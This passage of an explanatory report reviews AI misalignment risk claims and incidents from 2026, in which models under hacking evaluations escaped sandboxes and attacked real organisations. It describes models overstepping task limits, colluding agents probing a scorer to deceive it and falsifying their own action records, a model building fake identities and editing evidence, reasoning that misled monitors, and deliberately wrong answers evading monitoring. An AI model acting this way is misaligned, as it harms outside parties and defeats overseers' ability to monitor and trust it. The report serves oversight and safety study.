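Zvi accepts that Claim 1 is probably true for now and that "low" is a fair rating overall. He is less convinced by the evidence, because a model with strong covert abilities might recognise the tests meant to measure them. He also thinks evaluation awareness undermines Anthropic's alignment assessment more than the company acknowledges, especially if the model is dangerously misaligned, which is the case that matters.

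He also objects to the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic treats context-dependent misalignment as less threatening because it arises in fewer situations. But those might be situations in which the model is confident that nobody is testing it, or has enough power to gain a lot by acting. The model's most harmful behavior could occur in such situations even if they are rare.

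Zvi finds Claim 7 the least convincing. Anthropic listed eight pathways, explained why each was unlikely to lead to catastrophe, and took this as evidence about the overall danger. Zvi replies that the eight would be a fair sample only if Anthropic had not prepared for them specifically. A company's defences against the dangers it has thought of are weak evidence of how it would cope with one it has missed. His example is the recent incidents at OpenAI, where most of the harm was a side effect of agents pursuing other goals, while the threat model in Anthropic's report concentrates on intentional harm.

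Claim 5 depends on Anthropic catching at least one attempt before a model succeeds. Zvi challenges this by asking, "are you sure you would notice?" Claude models had broken into real systems during cyber evaluations that were mistakenly connected to the internet, and Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its records.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) supports both sides. The company's first search missed a set of transcripts containing an incident from January, which was found only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar or greater severity. So it can find such behaviour when it searches thoroughly enough, but this time it took about seven months. Discovery that late is some use against a slow campaign of sabotage but very little against a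 single irreversible act. However, the incidents happened during evaluations, and Claim 5 is mainly about the models' everyday work inside the company.

In one of the incidents, which also bears on Claim 1, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic judged that the model had clear evidence to the contrary and that its actions were consistent with knowing it was on the real internet. If so, its written reasoning was a poor guide to what it knew. But its actions were plainly visible, which one would not expect from a model that was very good at acting covertly.

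### Why better models weaken the case

As its models have improved, Anthropic has changed which of their limitations it relies on. In 2025, its first claim about Opus 4 was that the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks of any kind. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 instead claimed that the model could not undermine the alignment assessment, based partly on its limited reliability on complex tasks. By August, the leading claim was that models could not do such tasks covertly. It is easy to recognise from everyday use that a model fails at long tasks in general, but much harder to be sure that a model that succeeds at them could not do so in secret.

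Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk have risen. It called the risk from Opus 4 very low but not negligible. In April 2026 it called the risk from Mythos Preview very low but higher than for previous models, and said it would have to speed up its work on protections to keep risks low. In August the rating rose to "low", as ai.rud.is notes. For misalignment that arises by itself and leads to harm along the eight pathways, Anthropic thought its claims supported "very low", but it chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. It separately rated the risk from deliberately built-in misalignment as low.

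The inability could also disappear quickly. For example, OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate wrong answers but missed most of GPT-6 Astra's. Those models aren't Anthropic's, and they were following instructions. But the change came within one generation, and Anthropic publishes its risk reports only every three to six months. Faster research would make each report outdated even sooner, and METR thinks the July models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

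The same test results also become harder to interpret. If a future model does well on tests of covert ability, Claim 1 is false. If it does badly, it could still lack the ability or have become good enough to hide it, and the second explanation becomes more likely as the model's other skills improve. In the pilot report, Anthropic expected that relatively near-future models might be able to deliberately subvert many of its alignment assessments and safeguards.

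A developer that can no longer argue that its model is incapable of causing harm has to show that its controls would hold or that the model can be trusted. METR's review of Anthropic's case gave little weight to either argument. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

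## Capability tests that reached real computer systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI models had attacked real people or organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. To measure that ability, testers tell a capable model to attack something and turn off the safeguards that would normally stop it. Only the limits of the test environment and the model's restraint then protect outsiders, and in these cases neither prevented the attacks.

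Testers also run these tests many times, which gives rare behaviour more chances to occur. In its first review, Anthropic found that models had broken into real systems in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. If runs were independent, 10,000 runs at that rate would have about a 35% chance of at least one such accident, and 100,000 runs about a 99% chance.

### The Hugging Face incident

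In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve hidden text. The models worked in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they escaped the sandboxes through previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service, then attacked Hugging Face. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some.

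According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials and some internal data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had used other people's accounts on four more services. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

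Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. Its staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring led it to the agents only on 19 July, six days after the main intrusion ended. The company connected them to the intrusion the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

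OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and gaining internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue. In early July, agents overloaded the shared service and it failed. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders handling the failure had not understood how much the agents were communicating. By 8 July, agents were communicating again.

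OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. A few agents refused.

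Tasks that the agents could not solve were a major cause of the incident. No OpenAI model had previously solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Many agents had already found the hidden text by cheating, but thought an automated scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's scorer did not, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

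OpenAI first said that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. That is more troubling than a search for answers, because a way to deceive the scorer could make any result unreliable. Some agents also learned to falsify the records of their own actions, which testers use to decide whether a model solved a task honestly. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale.

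The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July, a restriction that Fortune (2026) also noted. Their remit excluded the warnings during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators reported no important redactions beyond those they marked.

After the incident, OpenAI paused one stage of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the incident and to evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging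 Face specifically".

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases the company found after OpenAI's disclosure, all in tests built by Irregular. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the test machines were connected to the internet, and neither company knew.

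Anthropic came across the fourth, the January case that its first search had missed, while collecting transcripts for METR.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
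| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's systems | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Two of the affected organisations had not noticed the intrusion when Anthropic first contacted them. In the wider search of about 481 million transcripts, a first pass selected 9.2 million for a Claude model to review. The search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that the method works, though it might still miss incidents unlike those four.

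### The UK institute's incident

In July, AISI compared two cyber ranges by running seven models on them 122 times in total. It had connected the models to the internet so that they would have the same tools as a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

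In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test. It created fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code. When others publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

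The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. It stopped all the runs within about an hour. Nobody was monitoring the test itself as it ran.

Anthropic had said that its own four incidents involved no attempt to conceal evidence. That is harder to say of Mythos 5's conduct in the AISI test, because the model deceived people about what its code did, though it did so visibly, on a public website.

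### Separating the causes

Three kinds of failure contributed to these incidents: people made mistakes setting up the tests, models acted on a false belief that nothing around them was real, and models exceeded their task when they had reason to know better.

Every case involved set-up mistakes. Anthropic's models had an unintended connection, and their prompts did not limit where they could look for the hidden text. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly prohibited the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten runs with this mistake, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But AISI also saw misconduct in runs with correct instructions, so the mistake cannot explain all the misconduct.

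Anthropic at first explained its incidents mainly by the models' mistaken but arguably reasonable belief that real systems were simulated. In July, it therefore called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". If this belief was the cause, better evidence that the systems were real should have stopped the models. Anthropic tested this by restarting the models partway through the recorded runs with altered evidence.

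The three models Anthropic tested in this way responded differently. Opus 4.7 continued the attack much less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised it. The internal research model had stopped by itself in the original run but carried on in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. Mythos 5 carried on as the evidence that the system was real became clearer, even though it acknowledged more often that it might do harm, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

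In September, Anthropic therefore withdrew its first explanation. It concluded that Claude had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing its task. It also said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. The company still found no goals beyond the assigned task, and considered this conduct unlikely in ordinary use.

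OpenAI's agents were the clearest example of models exceeding their task, because some wrote that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised and then attacked it anyway. OpenAI attributed this behaviour to cheating, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It also found that training had rewarded attempts to cheat by probing the test infrastructure, and that these attempts had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

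### Disagreement over the newer models

Anthropic simulated the situation in which Mythos 5 had published the malicious package. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thought changes to its training had probably helped, and found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

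On 23 October, Anthropic and AISI published separate studies of the AISI incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers nine runs in which Mythos 5 exceeded its limits, out of 43. Both studies found that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test.

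In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise testers not to dismiss misbehaviour as harmless play when a model says that its surroundings are simulated. In AISI's replications, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

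A model's false reasoning can also mislead monitors. Anthropic tested new monitors on the records of its first three incidents. Those that read the model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because they wrongly concluded from that reasoning that everything was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

### Safer tests and what they cost

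All three organisations stopped some tests and changed how they run tests. OpenAI now isolates its test environments more strictly and monitors every training run and test in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company also built the decoy-target test that it later used on Astra.

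This monitoring might have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI found that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company had similar monitors in July but did not use them on these tests.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models until testers had adopted the new rules in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Tests must by default run without internet access, and testers must check the isolation before each one, confirm that the task is solvable and monitor the model throughout. Testers must state in the prompt which targets are allowed, and should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", not as claims about the environment that may be false. AISI's later experiment with Astra supports this rule, since a clearer instruction nearly eliminated attacks outside the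 exercise.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened control of internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran. In the meantime, Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time, with Mythos 5.1, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). Nobody has established that the incident was the reason. METR (2026) searched its own tests and, by the end of August, had found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders.

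Stricter isolation makes a test less realistic. Real attackers can download tools, look up documentation and study their targets online, so a model tested without internet access may perform worse than it would for an attacker. A monitor that ends a run at the first forbidden action prevents harm, but testers then can't see what the model would have done next. Testers can supply approved tools or simulate part of the internet, but this takes work, and models may detect flaws in the simulation.

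Developers also have to decide how strong the sandbox should be before they know how capable the model is. ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI's sandbox was itself software with unknown flaws. The cautious course is to assume that a new model is more capable than the last one, build the sandbox to contain it, and add protections that do not all depend on the same software.

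Developers disclosed much of this voluntarily, and a proposed American law would not necessarily require them to do so. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress on 23 July, cites the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. But the breach happened during a structured test, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill requires companies to report serious events only when they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".
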